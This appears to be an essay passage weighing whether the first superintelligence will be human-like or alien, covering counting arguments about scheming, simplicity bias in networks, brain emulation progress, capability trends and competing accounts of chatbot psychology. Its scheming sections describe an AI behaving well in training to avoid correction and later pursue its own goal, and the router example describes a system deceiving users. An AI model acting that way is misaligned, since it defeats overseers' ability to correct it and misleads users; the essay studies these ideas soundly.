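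He also cited experiments on how little networks vary. In one, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. In another, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and the combined networks worked. This is good evidence that networks with similar training resemble one another. It is weaker evidence that they resemble people, because networks could be very similar to one another and still be very different from us. To show that they resemble people, Pope has to rely on the human data and on the likeness between brains and networks. The argument from data also applies best to pretraining, and it weakens as developers do more of the training by reinforcement, which can reward methods no human would use.

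### Counting schemers

The most detailed version of the counting argument concerns scheming. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that behaves well in training as a way of gaining power later for some goal of its own. Scheming is only about motives, so a schemer need not be alien (people can scheme too), and an AI with very strange workings could be perfectly honest. But the argument has the same form as the one for alien minds, and its critics have examined it closely.

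Carlsmith imagines developers who reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model that earns a high reward without scheming needs a quite specific goal, such as the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins now and avoid correction. There seem to be many more ways to be a schemer, so training will probably produce one.

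Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob prefers, we learn only a little about where he ate from the number of restaurants. Carlsmith also supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome these odds, and a very large training run may involve more than a million. The 2¹⁰⁰ is made up, as he says, and a training step will not necessarily remove the half we want removed. Still, the example shows that training can overcome a huge ratio in relatively few steps if it pushes in the right direction.

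Belrose and Pope (2024) go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, arguing that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. They discuss a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers after training on only 992 problems. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all 992 training problems right, and practically all of those give wrong answers to most of the other problems. Counting would therefore lead us to expect the network to overfit, fitting its training examples but failing on new ones, when in fact it learned to add.

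Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples, but ordinary training consistently avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training produced networks that reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

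Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give outcomes equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. They say it works for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners quite often. They reject the principle and put the chance that schemers will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

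The argument about overfitting isn't enough to support that figure. If a count is a bad guide, we lose a reason to expect schemers, but we don't learn that they are rare. Carlsmith also responded that people need something like the principle. If we know only that one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer, it would be odd not to doubt that a resident picked at random is the murderer.

### The bias towards simple functions

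The addition network succeeded because training strongly favours some solutions over others. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured this preference in a case small enough to analyse. Its networks computed rules that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

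The researchers first gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Simple rules came up far more often than an even spread would predict. The pattern follows an approximate upper limit:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here, f is a rule, P(f) is the chance that random weights produce it, and a and b are constants. K(f) is the rule's complexity, which the researchers estimated by how well its list of 128 answers compresses. A list that just repeats "yes" compresses very well, so it has low complexity and a relatively high chance of appearing.

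But there are far more complex rules than simple ones. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner that was equally likely to pick any rule would nearly always pick a complex one. In an ordinary network, the bias toward simple rules roughly cancels this growth, so random weights are about as likely to produce a simple rule as a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than guessing on the test, as the counting argument predicts. The trained networks did much better when the correct rule was simple. When the researchers started the networks with more widely spread weights, which weakens the preference for simplicity, the networks made many more mistakes on the simple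 rules. This is fairly strong evidence that the bias was responsible for the better results, because the change affected the bias but not the set of possible rules. When the correct rule was very complex, all the learners did badly.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains why we might expect such a bias. The procedure that turns weights into a rule is simple, even though the rules can be very complicated, and large networks have far more weights than they need. Many different settings of the weights can therefore produce the same simple rule.

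Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random starting weights would give a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. The chance is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is like correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The model exists despite these odds because its developers trained it rather than relying on chance.

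Scherlis and Belrose do think a kind of counting helps explain which networks training finds. Their "volume hypothesis" is that training lowers the error and, among the networks with low error, tends to find those that take up more room in the space of possible weights. They found that networks that overfit take up less room. They doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which a network's chance of being found depends only on its error and its share of the starting weights. Mingard and colleagues report that random sampling and ordinary training give similar results to a first approximation, but they analyzed networks that classify inputs, which are very different from a superintelligence with plans.

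Favoring simplicity is different from favoring human likeness. Representing human beliefs and wishes may well be the simplest way for a model to predict human writing, but the simplest goals for an agent could be unlike ours. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay suggested that the simplest goal might be something like "blackness", which would be a disaster. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm, but nobody knows how well this matches what training favors in a large model.

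### What good behaviour in training leaves open

Hubinger had a different answer to the argument about overfitting. He thinks Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of curves. Suppose the training data lie on a straight line. Only one line passes through them, but infinitely many wiggly curves do, so counting curves suggests that a network will learn a wiggly one. Counting programs favours the line, as networks do, because a great many programs draw the same line. We can take the shortest one and add useless instructions to it in any number of ways. Hubinger says the arguments for scheming that he likes have always been about ways of setting up the network, not about its outward behaviour.

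This avoids the absurd prediction, but it makes the counting argument much harder to use. Someone would have to estimate how much of the space of weights corresponds to schemers and how much to everything else, and nobody has done this for a capable model.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to scheme and still earn a high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal. Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as reasonable, and that experience has refuted it. Carlsmith thinks this shows only that training selects against overfitting. Similarly, if Bob plays golf in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn that he likes golf but still know little about his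 taste in food. To rule out schemers, the critics would have to identify what training selects for and show that schemers lack it.

Carlsmith's challenge is serious because different motives can produce the same behaviour. In a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues, an AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right. It had learned to head right, and nothing in its training had distinguished this from seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. This is encouraging, because the AI could instead have learned some bizarre rule that also fit those levels.

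The same remedy may not work for an AI that understands its situation. The game-playing AI did not know it was in training. An AI that did know, and that wanted paperclips in the long run, could collect the coin wherever the researchers put it, so more examples would not reveal its real goal. In *Summing up Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks why we would assume that training had produced a non-schemer if schemers would do almost as well as any other model and many different goals would lead to scheming.

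Belrose and Pope dispute the picture of the mind behind this question, which seems to be that an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents we could swap from coins to paperclips without changing its skills. They think a trained network is more likely to contain many habits that depend on context, and that a "goal" is our summary of how it behaves. If so, there is no separate list of goals to count. Their view is plausible for a system that mostly reacts to what is in front of it, but less convincing for one that makes long plans, as Carlsmith pointed out with the example of someone who buys a plane ticket because he wants to be in New York. His goal explains the purchase, and would also explain a train ticket if there were no flights. How far we can count the goals of future systems probably depends on how much they plan in this way.

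### Would evolved extraterrestrials be more like us?

In 2022 Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, compared intelligent species that evolved elsewhere with superintelligent AIs built using something like present methods. He expects the extraterrestrials to have more in common with us. This improves on simply counting possible minds, because Soares considers what each process tends to produce. On his view, a mind's origin largely determines what kind of mind it is.

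Soares is thinking mainly of values. Evolution favours creatures that survive and multiply, on Earth and presumably elsewhere, while developers train an AI to do well at tasks they have chosen. He thinks humans care about strangers because our ancestors depended on people outside their families, they weren't clever enough to work out exactly how much each kindness would benefit them, and natural selection was too slow to reduce their generosity. He doesn't know how often this combination occurs among intelligent species, but he thinks AI training is much less likely to reproduce it. In his opinion, even rewarding AIs for multiplying would not help much, because their design is so different from that of living things.

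He expects a similar gap in conscious experience. He gave a chance of about 90% that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious, but he was much less sure about extraterrestrials. He described his figures as rough and off the cuff. He also allowed that evolved species might share almost nothing with us, and that it is hard to generalise from one example.

That last difficulty is a large one, because we have seen only one species build an advanced civilisation, and evolution on Earth has also produced octopuses and parasitic wasps. Soares himself imagines intelligent ants who trade with us only because they can't get away with killing us and laying eggs in our bodies. Another problem is that he compares extraterrestrials in general with AI whose builders have failed to give it the goals they wanted, so some of the AI's distance from human values is there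 by definition. He argues separately that this failure is the likely outcome, but anyone who doubts that will not accept the comparison either.

Pope's objection also applies. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, none of which an extraterrestrial would have read. Pope adds that evolution could directly shape only the brain's reward system and way of learning, and we acquired our values from experience, whereas training adjusts the workings of an AI itself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Soares and Yudkowsky's book for basing its prediction of alien preferences on an analogy with evolution and offering no theory that data could test.

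Soares and his critics may each be right about different traits. Natural selection could give an extraterrestrial the motives that Bostrom expected of evolved aliens, such as fear of injury, which a language model has no obvious need to acquire. Human text could give the model our languages, our concepts and a detailed knowledge of what we value, none of which an extraterrestrial would have on arrival. But the model could know what people value without wanting it, so its greater likeness to us is clearest in its ideas and least certain in its motives, which Soares expects to be strange.

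## Which route reaches superintelligence first?

If a mind's origin shapes it so much, it matters a great deal which of the four routes reaches superintelligence first. By late 2026, large networks trained on data were well ahead. Ten years earlier, though, the economist Robin Hanson argued that emulated people would probably arrive before any comparable AI, and some of his reasons are still good. Emulation is also the route whose missing parts researchers have listed most carefully, so it is a sensible place to start.

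### Scanning a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulating the model on a computer. Someone must first decide how much detail to capture. Their plan assumes "scale separation", which means that detail below some size doesn't affect what the whole brain does. Computers work like this, since we can predict what a program will do from its ones and zeros without following the electric currents in the chip. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such cut-off. Most of the experts they informally polled at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought an emulation would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them. For that, a scan would need to pick out features 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across in slices 50 nanometres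 thick.

A connectome is a complete map of an animal's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Neuroscientists have finished connectomes only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly, female | 139,255 in the brain | Whole brain, about 50 million synapses |
| Fruit fly, male | Over 166,000 in the brain and nerve cord | Both, 125 million synapses |
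| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, about 16,000 cells |

The male fly's map is the largest by number of neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone* and wrote that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". The human sample is less than 0.0001% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

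The cost of reconstructing neurons has fallen quickly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that it was about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and more tangled than a young fish's. Most of the money goes on proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Better software could remove much of this expense. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods have cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more, which brings the cost of proofreading a cubic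 millimetre close to the cost of imaging it.

The microscope work would remain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives rough estimates made with help from an AI model. Scanning a human brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A faster optical method, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve the synapses, might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Engineers would have to combine the best existing optics with the best existing tissue preparation, which they have not yet done at the necessary resolution. Scanning a human brain therefore looks like a huge industrial project that needs no new science.

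### Turning the map into a model

A connectome shows which neurons touch and at how many points. Modellers have to separately measure or guess how strong the signal at each contact is, how the contact changes when the animal learns, and what happens when a hormone arrives.

Knowing the wiring of the worm C. elegans has not yet been enough to emulate the animal. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of work. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an emulation of an invertebrate. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or to follow a scent. A later model, BAAIWorm, zigzags realistically but cannot learn either, because its connections are fixed. One reason for the slow progress is that the wiring does not fully predict how signals travel. When researchers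 stimulated neurons in living worms and recorded how others responded, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often departed from the wiring diagram because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Recordings of living brains would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no case of anyone recording more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. For mammals, they expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording out of reach for the foreseeable future. Researchers can take a dead brain apart slowly, but they have to record a live one while it works. To emulate a human brain, they would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which is an unsolved problem.

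According to the LessWrong memo, learning is the hardest part of brain emulation. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, partly because the microscopes that show synapses clearly destroy the tissue, so it can be imaged only once. An emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. If the synapses changed but the learning rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after years on a drug that altered mood and memory. Growing neurons in dishes and measuring how they change would cost perhaps $100 million for a million measurements, or $5–10 billion for a hundred million, and nobody knows how many are needed.

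Because of these difficulties, Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Both must produce the right outputs, but an emulation must also do so through the same internal causes as the original. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

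Despite its name, the Stanford Digital Brain Project counts as simulation. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes volunteers who watch and listen to natural scenes and say what they experienced, while scanners outside the head record their brain activity. The team hopes to build a predictive model from these data. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), collecting the data should take five years, and there are doubts about whether the model will be feasible or useful. These scanners can't distinguish single neurons. The model might be valuable to doctors, but it would not copy anybody's mind.

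### Running the model

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power emulating a human brain would need at each level of detail. For example, to track electrical activity within each neuron, they divide the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 calculations per step, and there are 10,000 steps per second, so the total is about 10²² calculations per second.

| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) | When $1 million buys enough processing |
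|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048–2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion | 2111–2201 |

The earlier dates follow if computers get ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, as supercomputers had been doing, and the later ones if this takes 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary machines. A project with $1 billion to spend could subtract 11 years from the earlier dates or 19 from the later ones. The workshop preferred the levels in the second to fourth rows, which differ by a factor of ten million. Based on these figures, Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation might be possible before mid-century if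 electrical detail was enough.

The most optimistic date has already passed. According to the memo, the H100, a common AI chip, performs 6.7 × 10¹³ calculations per second of the relevant kind. Reaching 10¹⁸ would therefore take about 15,000 of them, far more than a million dollars can buy. Memory is now a tighter limit than speed. The memo's central estimate is that a realistic emulation would need 20,000 H100s, mostly to store the state of its synapses. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run, and it would think at one to about five times human speed.

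The first emulation would probably not be a superintelligence. It would be one human mind, run at enormous expense and thinking somewhat faster than other people. To make it greatly exceed the best humans, its makers would have to run it much faster, run many cooperating copies, or improve the mind itself. Running it faster or copying it would take far more or far better hardware, and improving it would take the understanding of the brain that emulation was meant to make unnecessary.

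The main obstacle to brain emulation is data rather than hardware, according to the key findings published with the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The findings suggest that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could plausibly arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026, a start-up called Eon Systems said it had emulated the full brain of a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that, according to the company, the emulation had over 125,000 neurons and was connected to a simulated body. A video showed the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its head, and eating.

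Three days after the video, Eon Systems published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons wired according to the female fly's connectome. Every neuron works by the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, slowly leaking charge, firing when it reaches a threshold, and starting again. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an independent check by a Russian science newspaper, points out that only the wiring and the number of contacts were measured. Software predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold because nobody can measure it cell by cell.

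When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in this simple model, activity spread through the network to MN9, a neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the same cells in living flies. Some, but not all, of the predictions held.

Most of the shortcuts are in the virtual body. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful of them. The team chose by hand how strongly each should affect movement, and controllers trained to imitate real flies turned these few commands into steps. The brain model might therefore signal a left turn, but the controllers work out how to move the six legs. Eon acknowledges that the fly's vision is "somewhat 'decorative'" and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. It also cautions against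 taking the result as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

Leaving out the body may matter more than it seems. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, which *Nature* published in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour, instead of the brain directing everything. Eon's fly is a useful test bed, but it falls well short of what Zanichelli and colleagues mean by a faithful emulation. Shiu presumably agrees, since he worked on both the fly and their report. A human brain also has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's brain.

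### Hanson's case for emulations first

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy run by emulated people, whom he calls ems. He expects them because he regards the mind as a program like the old software that a company depends on but nobody understands any more. The company's engineers could study the software and write a new version, but it is often easier to write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old machine, and run the original program on that. To emulate a mind, we would need good scans, good models of each type of brain cell, and fast, cheap computers. All three were improving steadily, and none required a theory of intelligence.

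He thought ems might arrive within about a century, but he expected ordinary AI to take much longer. When he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in the previous twenty years, they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

The usual reply is that engineers don't have to copy nature. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note that people achieved flight once they stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics. This shows that copying may be unnecessary, but not that it is slower. Early aircraft designers had a theory of lift, and Hanson argued that nobody had such a theory of thought.

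The success of training damaged Hanson's argument. He assumed that the alternative to copying a mind was to understand one well enough to write it by hand. Developers of language models do neither, because training finds the program for them. They need neither a scan nor a theory of intelligence, and doing without such a theory was the main advantage he claimed for emulation. The researchers' estimates of 5–10% that he cited have also aged badly. This does not refute his claims about emulation itself. If training stopped producing better systems, copying a brain could again be the most straightforward plan, though scanning and modelling are still far from ready.

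### Why brain-like AI would probably beat emulation

Emulating someone would require both the rules by which neurons work and learn and a complete scan of that person's brain. A brain-like AI needs only the rules, which can be approximate, because it can acquire its own knowledge by learning. A small error might turn an emulation into a different person, but the same error in an AI might only make it a slightly worse learner, or even a better one. Partial success in brain science could therefore be much more useful for building an AI than for emulating a person. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the likely uses of partial results, and in his 2014 book Bostrom worried that a push for emulation might produce brain-like AI instead.

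There is one way for emulation to come first, because copying a brain does not require understanding how it produces thought. If scanning matured first and researchers then obtained the learning rules by brute force, by simulating the molecules in a synapse, they could start up an adult mind at once. Anyone building a brain-like AI would still have to choose its wiring and drives and then teach it. The reverse order seems more likely, because researchers test their models on small circuits and publish what they find long before anyone scans a whole human brain.

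Researchers also don't know many of the principles that brain-like AI would need. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the cortex selects which of its trillions of synapses to adjust after a person makes a mistake. They do not know exactly why some changes last for years while others fade, or how the brain's many chemical signals alter its learning in different situations. Byrnes treats the circuits behind human social instincts as an open problem. A developer could build a "controlled" brain-like AI without solving that problem, but would need to solve it to build one with human-like drives.

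Progress so far has been limited to parts of the brain. Januszewski and Jain describe a new wiring study of an electric fish, which combined a connectome with other data to explain how one circuit learns to predict sensations. They call it the most complete account yet of learning in a vertebrate brain, but it covers only part of the hindbrain. Brain research may also do little to speed up AI. The LessWrong memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Artificial neural networks took their basic idea from neuroscience decades ago but have since developed separately. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary from the same project as the emulation report, describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains.

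### Enhancement and the length of a childhood

Biological enhancement begins with a working human mind, so it avoids most of these problems, but it is slow. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, reads their DNA, and implants the one with the highest predicted score for some trait. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much this could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the genetic differences among siblings that a test could use have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would then be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos would raise the gain to only 18.8 points.

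These figures assume a nearly perfect genetic test. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated an average gain of about 2.5 points using the predictors available in 2019. Better predictors would raise this gain, but only up to Shulman and Bostrom's limit.

A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053 and could then have children with someone whose parents had also used selection. If the family continued this way, with each generation taking roughly 25 years and gaining the full 11.5 points, five generations would add about 58 points in 125 years. Starting from an average family, this would produce people with IQs near 158, which some living people already have. They would be brilliant but would not greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

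Gene editing could in principle go further, because it is not limited to variants that the parents carry. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after he had edited one gene in their embryos to try to protect them from HIV. But thousands of variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, and nobody has shown that they can safely edit hundreds of them in a human embryo. A more radical proposal is to turn cells from embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the selection many times in a laboratory. If this ever worked in humans, it could fit several generations of selection into a few years, but the resulting baby would still take about twenty years to grow up. A child from an embryo implanted in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would be not quite three years old in November 2026.

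### How fast trained networks are improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, according to METR's January figures. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the stricter standard of success in 80% of attempts.

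A horizon of 16 hours means success half the time at tasks of that length, which would be a poor record for an employee. Most of the tasks involve software, and they have clear instructions and definite scoring, unlike much of what people do at work. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its test has too few tasks that long. The latest models may be far better than Mythos Preview, but this test can't reliably measure the difference.

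Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the recent trend at about 14 points a year, faster than before 2024 but fairly steady since. No score on the index corresponds to superintelligence, so we cannot use the trend to predict when it will arrive.

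The companies' own figures are more dramatic and harder to check. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

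One independent test suggests that AI agents can write good code but are still poor at judging which experiment would answer a research question. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from machine-learning papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and newer models may do better. Still, a superintelligence would have to be better than the best researchers at this kind of judgement, and neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index measures it well.

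Despite these doubts, trained networks differ from the other routes in that they already do a good deal of paid cognitive work, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them. By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the LessWrong memo puts the field's annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. If AI systems learn to do research by themselves, they will probably speed up work on AI first, since that is what their developers use them for.

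### What forecasters expect

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents thought superintelligence would probably follow within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research might contribute most. Among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 46% included emulation in their answers, but none of the respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers did. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the rise of large language models.

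More recently, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Respondents considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle. But they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind, most likely because they thought it would mature sooner.

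In this survey, 89% of respondents thought a digital mind was unlikely to come before AGI. Most of them would presumably count a faithful human emulation as a digital mind, so few can have expected an emulation before AGI. The survey is only indirect evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because a digital mind might be no cleverer than an ordinary person, and a superintelligence might have no subjective experience. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously.

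Specialists in emulation do not seem to expect it soon either. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as inevitable but "likely a few decades away". The LessWrong memo predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. It estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow and helped with the research, a human emulation would still take about a year or more, because growing neurons, preparing tissue and testing the method on mice take time however intelligent the AGI is.

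### The order of arrival

A trained network will most likely reach superintelligence first, possibly with some ideas borrowed from the brain. A fully brain-like AI would probably come later, if anyone still wanted to build one, and a faithful emulation later still. Enhanced people might arrive before or after emulations, but probably not first. A long halt in AI development or an unexpected limit to what training can achieve could change this order. So could a discovery about how the cortex learns, which would favour brain-like AI and might let it learn with much less data or computing power than present methods need.

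On the strict definition of human-shaped, then, the first superintelligence will very probably be alien. That definition could go unmet long after the first emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like humans in general from one that recognisably reproduces a particular person, and the first success may well be of the general kind. Even a faithful copy would probably need large changes to become superintelligent, and by then it might have lost the original person's beliefs or personality.

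The middle definition is somewhat easier to meet, because it also includes a generic human emulation and a brain-like AI with human drives. But both are still behind trained networks, and the brain-like AI depends on someone working out our social instincts and choosing to build them in. A developer who understood how the cortex learns could have a powerful system well before that happened, and would have commercial reasons not to wait.

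Under the loose definition of "human-shaped", the forecast reverses if trained networks turn out to have motives like a person's. The leading route could then produce a human-shaped superintelligence before anyone has emulated even a mouse brain.

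## Are language models human-shaped or alien?

Under the loose definition, the character of the first superintelligence depends on the psychology of trained networks, which researchers can already study in systems people use every day. Researchers disagree about that psychology partly because the assistant could be human-shaped while the network that produces it is alien. The main accounts differ over whether the assistant or the network has the aims that drive the behaviour.

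### Three accounts of a chatbot

Marks and colleagues describe the persona selection model, an idea they credit to earlier writers. It holds that a network learns characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction, and that post-training mostly refines one of them. On this account, to predict the effect of training on a reply, we should ask what sort of character would give it, because the training will make the assistant more like that character, even in unrelated ways. If that is right, we can predict an assistant's behavior from its personality, preferences and beliefs, roughly as we would a person's.

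On the simulator view, the network has no more aims than the laws of physics do, and any plans or wishes in its output belong to the characters, so there is no other agent to worry about. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view. They allow a relaxed version in which post-training also adds simple mechanisms, such as a filter for sexual content.

On the shoggoth view, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant because that serves them. Just as an actor playing Hamlet could have the prince call for higher pay for actors, a shoggoth could change what the assistant says to suit its own aims. It could also stop playing the assistant in a situation unlike any in its training.

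There are also views in between. On the router view, post-training teaches the network a simple rule for choosing between characters, and the rule can serve an aim that none of the characters has. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives users although no character in it lies. On the actor view, another human-like character plays the assistant.

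| Account | Whose aims drive the behaviour? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Mainly the assistant's | Training on one narrow act spreads to other traits that go with it in human writing |
| Simulator | Only the characters' | Outside the assistant's own lines, the network continues a text in whatever way is likely, whether or not the assistant would like the result |
| Router | The characters', plus a simple aim in the rule that picks them | Behaviour always looks like some character's, but the choice of character serves a goal |
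| Shoggoth | The network's | In unusual situations, the system coherently pursues goals that fit no character |

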